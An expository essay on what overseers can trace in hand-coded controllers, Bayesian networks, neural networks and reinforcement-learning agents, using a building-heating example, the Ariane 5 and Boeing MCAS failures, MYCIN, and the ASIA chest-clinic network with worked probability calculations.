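# What overseers can trace inside hand-coded controllers, Bayesian networks, neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents

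## What does it mean to trace a decision, and in which kinds of system?

An artificial-intelligence (AI) system turns information into an output, which may be a prediction, recommendation, decision or action. The people who run the system and the people its outputs affect often want to know why it produced a particular output. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) mentions a bank customer who asks why her credit limit is so low, and points out that many laws and institutions rest on a right to ask such questions. To trace a decision is to follow it back through the variables and steps that produced it, and a trace is the record of doing so. How far back anyone can trace a decision depends partly on how the system was made. Programmers write some systems rule by rule. Others consist of a graph of probabilities, millions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, or a strategy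 that a program learned by trial and error.

An overseer is a person or body that must understand, approve, correct or stop an AI system, such as an engineer, auditor, operator or regulator. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if she has the power to change the system's behaviour or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to choose the right action, control over her own conduct, and the intention to avert the harm. Her knowledge doesn't have to be complete, on their account, as long as it is enough for her to do her job. Tracing helps only with knowledge, so an overseer who can trace a decision perfectly still can't reduce the risk if she has no way to intervene.

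What an overseer needs to trace depends on when she intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose contribution is necessary to the decision from a person who corrects the process from outside. The outside corrector may watch in real time, review logs afterwards, or set limits in advance. Their example is a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person can still adjust the distance at which braking starts. Someone reviewing logs can spend a week on one decision, but someone setting limits has to know how the system would behave in cases that have not happened yet, which she cannot learn from a trace of one past decision.

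### Variables, computation, objective

A full answer to "why did it do that?" covers the system's variables, its computation and its objective. A variable is any quantity the system stores or computes that can take different values, even if no one has named it. The computation is the series of steps that turns the variables' values into an output. The objective is the result that the decision served.

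An overseer can know the variables and computation behind a decision without knowing its objective. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the credit scores of the American firm FICO, which trains its models by logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include a borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments. Anyone with the inputs and weights can recompute a score exactly. The objective is harder to determine, because a lender could use the same score, computed the same way, to avoid defaults or to find the customers who will pay the most interest. Lipton also notes that borrowers can raise their scores by requesting larger credit lines while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Showing that the score tracks ability to repay therefore requires evidence from outside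 the formula. In systems that learn, training may also have produced an internal objective different from the one the designers specified.

Engineers usually use the word "traceability" for something broader than tracing a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on accountability in software engineering with AI agents, collects several official definitions. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships among such things as requirements, system elements and tests. A design principle from NIST, the American standards institute, requires that it be possible to trace security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they were taken. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) goes further and asks for an account of how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. These definitions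 mostly concern the records kept about a system. A company could link every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test, and still not know why the system turned down a particular applicant.

### Access and meaning

Access is the ability to record every number in a system. An overseer can have access without knowing the meaning of those numbers, or what they stand for.

Researchers can see every number inside a neural network and still not understand how it reaches its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses quantities as combinations of waves, and the researchers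 understood this only in retrospect. They could have printed every weight and intermediate value on the first day without recognising the method, even though the network was tiny and they already knew the answers to its sums.

Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* draws a similar distinction between "access opacity" and "semantic opacity", although its notion of access requires knowing what role an element plays in the whole, while access in the plain sense requires only the number. A system of rules stores its information as strings of symbols, which a reader can map onto things in the world. Facchini and Termine say the parameters of a deep neural network have a merely instrumental meaning, because they are whatever values keep the prediction error small. This is also why Rudner and Toner think "black box" is the wrong phrase for such networks. The parameters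 are easy to look at, but it is hard to use millions or billions of them to explain, for example, why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

An overseer may also know what a system's variables mean without being able to see their values. A manufacturer might publish a manual that names every variable in its product but refuse to release the values, and Facchini and Termine list commercial secrecy among the causes of access opacity. They also argue that whether a system is opaque depends on who is examining it and for what purpose, which seems right. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may learn as little from a short decision tree as from a deep network, because neither describes the mechanism in the cell. An overseer usually wants to know only why the system acted, and can learn that without learning whether the system was right about the world.

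### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, a distinction especially useful to an overseer. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

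Creel concludes that none of the three kinds of transparency guarantees another, and her cases show how each can fail separately. Climate models lose functional transparency as they accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason, until the description of the algorithm no longer matches what the program does. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew their algorithm but had misjudged how the code carried it out. When they computed the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip stored bits, so that a sound algorithm in correct code yields corrupt data. Only knowledge of the particular run would expose that.

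Creel applies this to neural networks too. Given an input and the weights, a patient person could follow the responses of thousands of artificial neurons, layer by layer, and arrive at the network's classification. But that person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that learning produces. Engineers know the learning algorithm well because they wrote it, but on Creel's analysis they lack functional transparency for the learned one.

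Lipton's division concerns what a person can do with a model. A model is simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each part, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. (He adds algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method: for a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, and for deep networks they have no comparable guarantee.)

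Simulating a model by hand is close to having access, while understanding its parts (decomposability) is close to having meaning. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. For example, a person could calculate a formula that adds three inputs labelled only A, B and C without knowing what they represent. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nevertheless treats every simulatable model as decomposable. This is true only if "simulate" already includes understanding, which seems to be how the survey uses the word, since it requires that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares models that people generally regard as interpretable, but still sorts them by Lipton's properties and keeps its ordinary decision trees shallow so that a reader can simulate them.

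Creel objects to simulatability because stepping through the path from one input to one output does not make the whole model transparent, since that path may happen to be a simple one. In the extreme case, the only path anyone could follow would be one that stops immediately with an error message. She allows that Lipton may have meant every path, since his wording is ambiguous. Lipton observes that a decision tree can grow enormous while the route from its root to any one leaf stays short. How much this matters depends on the overseer's task, because an auditor handling one complaint needs only one path, while a regulator deciding whether to approve the system needs something closer to the whole tree.

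### Four families of system

A hand-coded controller is a program whose rules a person wrote. Rudner and Toner give the example of a simplified aircraft autopilot that lifts the nose if it drops and rolls a little to the right if the plane banks left. Real autopilots have more complicated rules, but an investigator can still review a flight and identify which condition triggered which response. The variables usually have names, which the programmer chose. The objective is often not stated in the code, but in design documents or only in the programmer's head.

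A Bayesian network is a graph of named variables with a probability table for each. Together, the graph and tables define a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability for every possible combination of values. An arrow from "rain" to "wet road" means that the table for "wet road" gives different probabilities depending on whether it rains. Experts can draw the graph and fill in the tables, or estimate them from data. Once someone enters the values she has observed, the rules of probability give the probabilities of the remaining variables' values. These are degrees of belief, and somebody has to add a rule for choosing an action based on them.

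A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the error in the output. Rudner and Toner contrast this with a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. That model has one parameter for age and another for schooling, and a reader can compare the two. No parameter in a deep network has such a specific meaning. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

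At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives information about the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and then receives a numerical reward set up by its designers. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also compute a value function, an estimate of the future reward obtainable from a given state or action. Lipton remarks in passing that reinforcement learning relies on a well-defined scalar objective, a single number to maximize. An overseer can therefore usually ask to see a written objective, which most hand-coded controllers don't have, though it shows only what the designers used in training.

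A system can belong to more than one of these families. Reinforcement learning is a way of training and a neural network is a way of representing a function, so one system can use both. An agent that meets only a few hundred states can keep its policy in a table that a person could read, but one that meets billions usually needs a neural network. Today's language-model agents, which write code, run commands and browse the web, are large neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further, partly by reinforcement learning. Engineers generally put hand-written rules around them, for instance to block certain commands. Such mixtures are one reason to be cautious about the older view that some families are transparent by nature.

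### One building, four ways to heat it

Imagine an office building with thirty rooms, one heat pump, and a thermometer in every room and on the roof. The price of electricity changes every hour. The overseer is the building manager, who has to answer complaints from tenants about the cold and from the owner about the bills. She could run the heating in any of four ways.

A fixed controller starts the heat pump whenever a room falls below 19 degrees between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a working day, and stops it when every room has reached 21 degrees.

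With a Bayesian network, the manager has a graph whose variables include the outdoor temperature, whether a window is open, whether the heat pump is running and whether a given room will be too cold at nine o'clock. The network gives a probability that the room will be too cold, and a separate rule starts the heat pump when that probability passes 30 per cent.

A neural network takes the past week's readings and the weather forecast and predicts how much heat the building will need in each of the next 24 hours. A scheduling program then decides when to run the heat pump.

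With a reinforcement-learning agent, no separate rule or scheduler stands between the learned part and the machine. Every fifteen minutes the agent sets the heat pump's power directly. Its designers trained it on a reward of comfort less energy cost:

reward = comfort − energy cost

The comfort score falls as room temperatures move away from 21 degrees, and the designers had to choose how many comfort points a unit of money is worth.

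The heat pump starts at four o'clock on a Tuesday morning in January, when the building is empty. The manager wants to know which readings led to the start, by what steps, and what purpose starting early served.

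## What does a hand-coded controller let an overseer read?

If the fixed controller runs the building, the manager can explain the 4 a.m. start quickly. The rule permits a start only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so either someone pressed the manual override or the controller had the wrong time. The log entry for the start shows a room temperature of 18.6 degrees and a time of 6:00, so the controller's clock was two hours fast. The controller had followed its rule, but a power cut at the weekend had upset its clock.

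She could work this out because a programmer had named the variables and written down the conditions. The form of the program determines what she has to look up.

### States, formulas and rules

The building's fixed controller is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one state from a fixed list and moves to another when written conditions are met. Its states are "off" and "heating". At 20 degrees the heat pump may be running or not, depending on which state the controller was already in, so the temperature alone doesn't explain what the controller is doing. A manager who knows both the state and the temperature has to check only one line of the rule.

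She can also look for cases that the programmer overlooked by reading the rule, without waiting for them to happen. The rule stops the heat pump only when every room has reached 21 degrees, so if one room is still at 20 at 6 p.m., the pump keeps heating an empty building, possibly for hours.

A feedback controller measures a result, compares it with a target (the setpoint) and acts on the difference (the error). The standard industrial version is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID controller, which adds up three terms:

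output = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × change in error

The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are fixed numbers that an engineer chooses. In continuous time, the accumulated error is an integral and the change in error is a derivative, which is why the controller is called proportional-integral-derivative (PID).

Suppose one office has an electric heater with a PID controller. The target is 21 degrees and the thermometer reads 17, so the error is 4. The accumulated error is 6. (Periods when the room was too warm count as negative, which is why the sum can be so small.) The error is changing by −0.5 per step, because the room is warming up. With gains of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4:

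output = 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.4 kW

The manager can now account for all of the 2.4 kilowatts. The heater supplies 2.0 because the room is cold now, another 0.6 because it has been cold on balance for some time, and 0.2 less because the room is already warming. She can also work out that a reading one degree higher would have cut the output by half a kilowatt if the other two terms had stayed the same. But she needs the accumulated error, which a log of only the last few minutes' temperatures wouldn't contain.

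If a draught from the corridor cools the thermometer to 17 degrees while the rest of the room is at 21, the controller computes the same error and the same 2.4 kilowatts, and overheats the office. The arithmetic in the trace is all correct, and the manager can't find the mistake there because the controller has no variable for draughts. To find it, the manager has to go into the room with a second thermometer. Unrecorded causes like this can also produce errors in much more sophisticated systems.

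The third common form is a rule base, a collection of if–then rules with a separate program, the inference engine, that works out which rules apply. One rule might turn off the heating in any room with an open window, and another might turn it on in any room below 10 degrees to protect the pipes. Both rules apply in a freezing room with an open window. Whether the heating comes on depends on how the inference engine settles conflicts, so a person can't tell from the rules alone. A longer list of rules also has more overlaps to check.

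### Following a decision back to a requirement

Engineers who investigate a controller usually start with its log. If the log holds every input and the stored values the program started with, they can replay the episode by running the same code on the same data and stopping wherever they like. A replay won't reproduce everything. For instance, it would miss the bits that cosmic rays flipped in Creel's balloon-borne telescopes, unless the log also recorded the corrupted values.

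A replay shows which line of code produced the output. To find out why that line exists, an engineer needs a link from the code to a requirement. In civil aviation the main standard for this is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, which manufacturers use to satisfy regulators. The amount of work it requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have, from no effect on safety to a catastrophe. For all but the least critical software, developers must link requirements to tests, and at the more critical levels they must also link requirements to source code. Reviewers can follow these links in both directions, to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested and code that isn't needed to meet any requirement.

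For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The heating rule starts the heating only when the room is cold, the hours are right and it is a working day. An engineer would run one test with all three conditions true, then three more, each with a different condition false.

Four tests are enough for that purpose, but they cover only four cases. Formal verification covers every case by proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. For a small state machine, a computer can do this by checking every state the machine can reach. For larger programs, engineers usually construct a logical argument and have a computer check each step. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists flight controls, railway controls, pacemakers and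 compilers among the software to which engineers have applied such methods, in whole or in part. It also quotes a 1995 warning that projects rarely prove everything. In the CICS project, one of the best-known cases of that time, engineers had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

An engineer could prove that the building's controller never starts the heat pump unless its clock reads between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The proof would be sound, and it would have held on that Tuesday in January, but it would cover only the clock's reading, not the actual time of day. Any such proof assumes that the sensors and clock are accurate, that the hardware executes the code correctly and that the specification is the right one. John Fox, a researcher on medical AI whom MIRI quotes, likewise argued in 1993 that the guarantee is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions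 and hazards of actual use. He added that real systems operate in surroundings that nobody can monitor completely.

### MYCIN and the reasons behind the rules

Rule-based systems were also the first AI programs to explain their reasoning at any length. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, gave advice on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to prescribe. It had several hundred rules and worked backwards. To identify the organism causing an infection, it looked for rules with a conclusion about the organism, then checked whether their conditions held, using other rules or the doctor's answers to its questions.

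When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion the rule would support. Typing "why" again displayed the next rule in the chain, which needed that conclusion. Asking "how" about a conclusion displayed the rules that had led to it. MYCIN produced these answers from a record of the rules it had used, so they were faithful, meaning that they reported what had actually caused the decision.

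William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they were not enough. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug accumulates in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. The physicians who supplied the rule knew this, but the rule contained only the age and the instruction. A doctor who asked "why" saw only the rule. Unless she already knew about the teeth, she couldn't judge whether to set the rule aside for a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection that no other available drug would treat.

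Clancey also found that the rules didn't explain the order of their conditions. One rule about meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. The age check added little medically and was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank, but nothing in the rule distinguished this common sense from the medical evidence. So MYCIN's trace recorded the whole computation, but a reader couldn't use it to tell which conditions mattered medically or why.

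*Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel, 2025) describes a tool that explains the conclusions of a rule base so that engineers can improve the rules. In a demonstration on loan applications, one applicant owes 2,000 dollars a month and earns 5,000. The full trace shows one rule dividing debt by income to get 0.4, and a second rule refusing anyone whose ratio exceeds about 0.35. The tool can also show only the last rule in the chain, compare the applicant with another one, or look for the smallest change that would reverse the result.

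The shorter explanations are easier to read, but they can mislead. In the plainest one, the applicant is ineligible because he is a person and has a debt ratio of 0.4. This omits the threshold and makes being a person look like a ground for refusal. The comparison with a successful applicant lists their credit scores, 680 and 700, next to their debt ratios, although the rule that refused the first applicant doesn't use the credit score. The full trace is better for an overseer because it includes the threshold of 0.35, but it doesn't explain why someone chose that number. Seneviratne and colleagues suggest that engineers use the comparisons to judge whether a threshold is too strict. This seems sensible, since an engineer can bring knowledge about borrowers that isn't in the rules.

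### Where the objective is

The setpoint is the nearest thing to an objective in a feedback controller. The manager can read the number 21 and change it, but she can't tell from it whether someone chose 21 degrees because tenants like it, because the lease requires it or because it was the factory setting. The gains raise the same difficulty. An engineer may have kept them low to spare the machinery or to save electricity, or may have stopped adjusting them once the complaints stopped.

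The fixed controller's working hours were presumably chosen to save money, but the code has no variable for money. If electricity became cheapest at four in the morning, the owner would want a different schedule, but the controller would keep to the old one. The manager would have to look up the aim in the specification. MYCIN is a partial exception, because its chain of rules started from the explicit goal of finding the organisms that needed treatment and recommending a therapy. Most controllers contain no explicit goal. They carry out steps that somebody once judged would serve a purpose, even after circumstances have changed.

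### Ariane 5: an unguarded variable

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of this sort of change in circumstances. According to the official inquiry report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began with a variable called BH, for "horizontal bias". The inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, calculated BH partly from horizontal velocity. The software then converted BH from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. BH was too large, so the conversion caused an error.

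The specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The investigators assembled an unusually good trace. They recovered both units near the launch site, read out their memories and checked the code. When engineers reran the software with the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way.

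Before the launch, engineers had examined every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk, including BH. To keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, they protected only four. They left BH and two others unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was right for Ariane 4, the rocket on which the system had originally flown, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

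Anyone who read the code could see that BH had no protection. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification for this in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had unintentionally hidden the assumption behind it from outside reviewers. The Board also found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The routine that calculated BH served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had kept it running for the first 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement, which allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 4 crews had used that feature once, in 1989.

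In the foreword to the same report, the chairman commended the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents. Links between requirements, code and tests help a reviewer check the requirements that exist, but here the important one was missing. Formal verification would have had the same problem, because a proof that BH stays within range has to assume a maximum horizontal velocity. Writing that assumption down might at least have led someone to check it. The Board recommended that engineers give the code's justification documents the same attention as the code.

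### MCAS: a reading the pilots could not see

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes its logic. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop this with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

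An engineer could draw MCAS's logic as a state machine on a single sheet of paper. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, MCAS operated as designed, but its input was false, as with the thermometer in the draught. The left-hand sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control. The aircraft hit the Java Sea and all 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

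The aircraft had a second sensor that would have exposed the error, but MCAS used only one. Whichever of the two flight computers was in charge determined the sensor. The left computer was in charge for the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated, so the same faulty sensor could trigger MCAS on one flight and not affect it on the next.

The flight recorder stored both readings, including the 21-degree difference on the flight before the accident, but the pilots saw neither because Lion Air had not bought the optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing's requirements also called for a warning on every aircraft whenever the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. The software activated this warning only on aircraft with the optional indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Comparing the requirements with the code and tests should catch this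 kind of discrepancy, but neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, noticed it before the aircraft entered service. Boeing found it in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

The pilots didn't know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training, with the FAA's agreement. The crew on the previous flight, which had the same faulty sensor, went through 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they cut off the electric trim, and then landed safely. KNKT concluded that pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of coping with it.

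Only the investigation revealed how the design had changed. Boeing originally limited each MCAS command to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. After low-speed flight tests showed that this was too little, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, enough for two uncorrected activations to move the stabilizer to its maximum nose-down position. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff but did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation had never reached the new limit at low speed or included repeated activations.

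Boeing had also rated the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It based this rating on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds, and the rating meant that Boeing did not have to do the more detailed analyses that look for single points of failure. An overseer could not have found the assumption by replaying the software, because it was not a variable in MCAS.

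A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. An international panel that examined the certification found that the FAA was not adequately aware of what MCAS did, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described a new version that turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. An engineer can read and test these short conditions, but the old conditions were also short enough to read and test.

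## What does a Bayesian network let an overseer read?

If the Bayesian network runs the building, the manager's explanation of the 4 a.m. start begins with a probability. The log shows a 35 per cent chance that room 12 would be too cold at nine o'clock, and the separate rule starts the heat pump above 30 per cent. She opens the table for that room. On a freezing night with the heat pump off, the room ends up too cold 25 per cent of the time if its window is shut and 75 per cent of the time if it is open. The network had no reading for the window, so the calculation used the usual 20 per cent chance that a tenant had left it open:

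0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

If a sensor had shown that the window was shut, the probability would have been 25 per cent and the heat pump would have stayed off. So the building started heating at four partly because the window might have been open, although it was probably shut.

In a Bayesian network, a variable that nobody has observed can still affect the result. All its possible values contribute at once, each weighted by its probability, whereas each condition in the fixed controller either held or didn't. The manager can read every number, but with more than a few variables it becomes hard to track how they combine.

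### Small tables for a large distribution

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows never lead in a circle. A Bayesian network defines the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

The vertical bar means "given", and each factor comes from one table.

The standard teaching example is ASIA, an imaginary chest clinic from Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*. It has eight yes-or-no variables. A visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely, and smoking makes both lung cancer and bronchitis more likely. A variable called "tuberculosis or cancer" is true if the patient has at least one of the two. The X-ray result depends only on that variable, while shortness of breath depends on it and on bronchitis.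 Written out, with "either" for "tuberculosis or cancer", the product is:

P(Asia) × P(smoker) × P(tuberculosis | Asia) × P(cancer | smoker) × P(bronchitis | smoker) × P(either | tuberculosis, cancer) × P(X-ray | either) × P(breathless | either, bronchitis)

Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, so a full list of their probabilities would need 255 numbers (the last follows because they add up to one). The network's tables need only 18. *example_chest*, a documentation page for the statistics package gRain, prints these tables, in which lung cancer affects 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of other patients. The X-ray is abnormal for 98 per cent of patients with tuberculosis or cancer and for 5 per cent of those with neither. A radiologist who thinks that 5 per cent is too low knows which number to dispute, but she could not find such a number among the weights of a neural network.

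### Which variables can matter

An overseer often wants to know whether one variable could have influenced another, such as whether an applicant's postcode could have affected a loan decision. In a Bayesian network, she can sometimes rule this out from the arrows, without looking at the probability tables. The test, called d-separation, depends on which way the arrows point along the paths between the two variables.

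A path can pass through a variable in a chain, as from a visit to Asia through tuberculosis to the X-ray. Once the doctor knows whether the patient has tuberculosis, the visit gives no further information about the X-ray. A path can also fork at a common cause. Lung cancer and bronchitis tend to occur together in this clinic because smoking causes both, but among smokers alone or non-smokers alone, one disease gives no information about the other. In both patterns, observing the middle variable blocks the path.

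Where two arrows meet at a common effect, the path between the causes is blocked until someone observes the effect or one of its consequences. In ASIA, tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent until someone observes "tuberculosis or cancer" or a consequence such as an abnormal X-ray. After that, evidence for one disease makes the other less likely, because it already accounts for the X-ray. This is called "explaining away". If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what has been observed, whatever numbers are in the tables.

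Henrion and Druzdzel, in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990), worked out when explaining away occurs. Suppose that two causes, a and b, are independent beforehand and that someone has observed their effect, c. Then evidence for one cause reduces belief in the other exactly when:

P(c | both a and b) × P(c | neither) < P(c | a only) × P(c | b only)

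For the abnormal X-ray, the left side is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960, so the condition holds easily. It can fail when the effect needs both causes, as in Henrion and Druzdzel's example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Once someone has seen smoke, finding the flammable material makes a source of ignition more likely. The arrows are the same as in the clinic, so an overseer has to consult the tables to know whether finding one cause makes the other more or less likely.

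### Following a patient through the clinic

A computer can calculate probabilities in such a network by message passing. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) sets out the steps. The program links each variable to every table that includes it, then computes messages along these links. A message is a list with one number for each value of a variable, showing how well that value fits the evidence from that side. To compute the message from A to B, the program multiplies the table at A by the messages that have reached A from everywhere except B, then sums over the variables that B doesn't involve. Leaving out B's message prevents the program from counting the same evidence twice.

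Suppose a patient has an abnormal X-ray and tests have ruled out tuberculosis. Before any observation, her probability of lung cancer is 5.5 per cent. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. In the X-ray table, an abnormal result has probability 0.98 with "tuberculosis or cancer" and 0.05 without it. The message to that variable is therefore (0.98, 0.05). Nobody has recorded whether the patient is short of breath, so the message from that side has two equal numbers and changes nothing.
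2. The next table combines this message with the absence of tuberculosis. If the patient has cancer, "tuberculosis or cancer" is true and the number is 0.98. If she doesn't, it must be false and the number is 0.05. The message to lung cancer is again (0.98, 0.05).
3. From the other side comes the information about smoking. Half the patients smoke, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055, and the message is (0.055, 0.945).
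4. The program multiplies the two messages. Cancer gets 0.055 × 0.98 = 0.0539 and no cancer gets 0.945 × 0.05 = 0.0473. Dividing 0.0539 by the total gives 0.533, or 53.3 per cent.

If the doctor has the X-ray but no test for tuberculosis, only the second step changes. An abnormal X-ray without cancer might then be due to tuberculosis, so the second number in the message rises from 0.05 to about 0.06, and the probability of cancer is 48.9 per cent. If the test confirms tuberculosis, both numbers are 0.98. The X-ray then gives no information about cancer, and the probability falls back to 5.5 per cent.

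An overseer can query every other variable in the same way. The published tables give these probabilities, in per cent:

| Variable | No observations | Abnormal X-ray | Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Smoker | 50.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 5.5 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| Tuberculosis or cancer | 6.5 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
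| Bronchitis | 45.0 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Shortness of breath | 43.6 | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Ruling out tuberculosis makes lung cancer more likely but "tuberculosis or cancer" less likely. Both changes are correct, but a doctor who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Sevilla notes that message passing gives exact answers when the network has no loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows) and generally approximate ones otherwise. ASIA has a loop, because smoking can lead to shortness of breath through cancer or through bronchitis. The loop doesn't make the answer inexact here because nobody has observed shortness of breath. If the doctor recorded that symptom, simple message passing would no longer guarantee the exact answer, and she would need a method that handles groups of variables together.

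### Explaining the evidence, the model and the reasoning

Carmen Lacave and Francisco Díez, who reviewed explanation methods for Bayesian networks in 2002, divided explanations into those of the evidence, the model and the reasoning. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues quote this division in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (2020).

An explanation is a set of values for the unobserved variables that would account for the evidence. One common choice is the most probable combination of values for all of them. For an abnormal X-ray in ASIA, this is a smoker with lung cancer, bronchitis and shortness of breath, who doesn't have tuberculosis and has never been to Asia. This combination has a probability of only about 24 per cent, and it includes bronchitis, which doesn't help explain the X-ray. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant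 Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, object that such explanations often contain too many variables. They look instead for the partial explanation that most raises the probability of the evidence, compared with what it would be if that explanation were false. Among the three diseases in ASIA, this method selects lung cancer alone, because an abnormal X-ray is about 16 times as likely with lung cancer as without it.

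An explanation of the model presents the knowledge in the graph and tables, whatever the patient's symptoms. For ASIA, it fits on one page. For larger networks, *BayesL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2025) presents a language for writing precise queries that a program can answer. Its running example is a network covering a student's intelligence, the difficulty of a course, the grade, a test score and a letter of recommendation. In one query, an overseer raises the probability that an intelligent student gets a high grade in a difficult course to 0.9, then asks whether a student with at least a medium grade and a good test score would have at least a 70 per cent chance of a strong letter. The program calculates a chance of about 81 per cent and returns "true". In the same query, the overseer asks whether intelligence and the letter are independent once the grade is known, which the program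 determines using d-separation.

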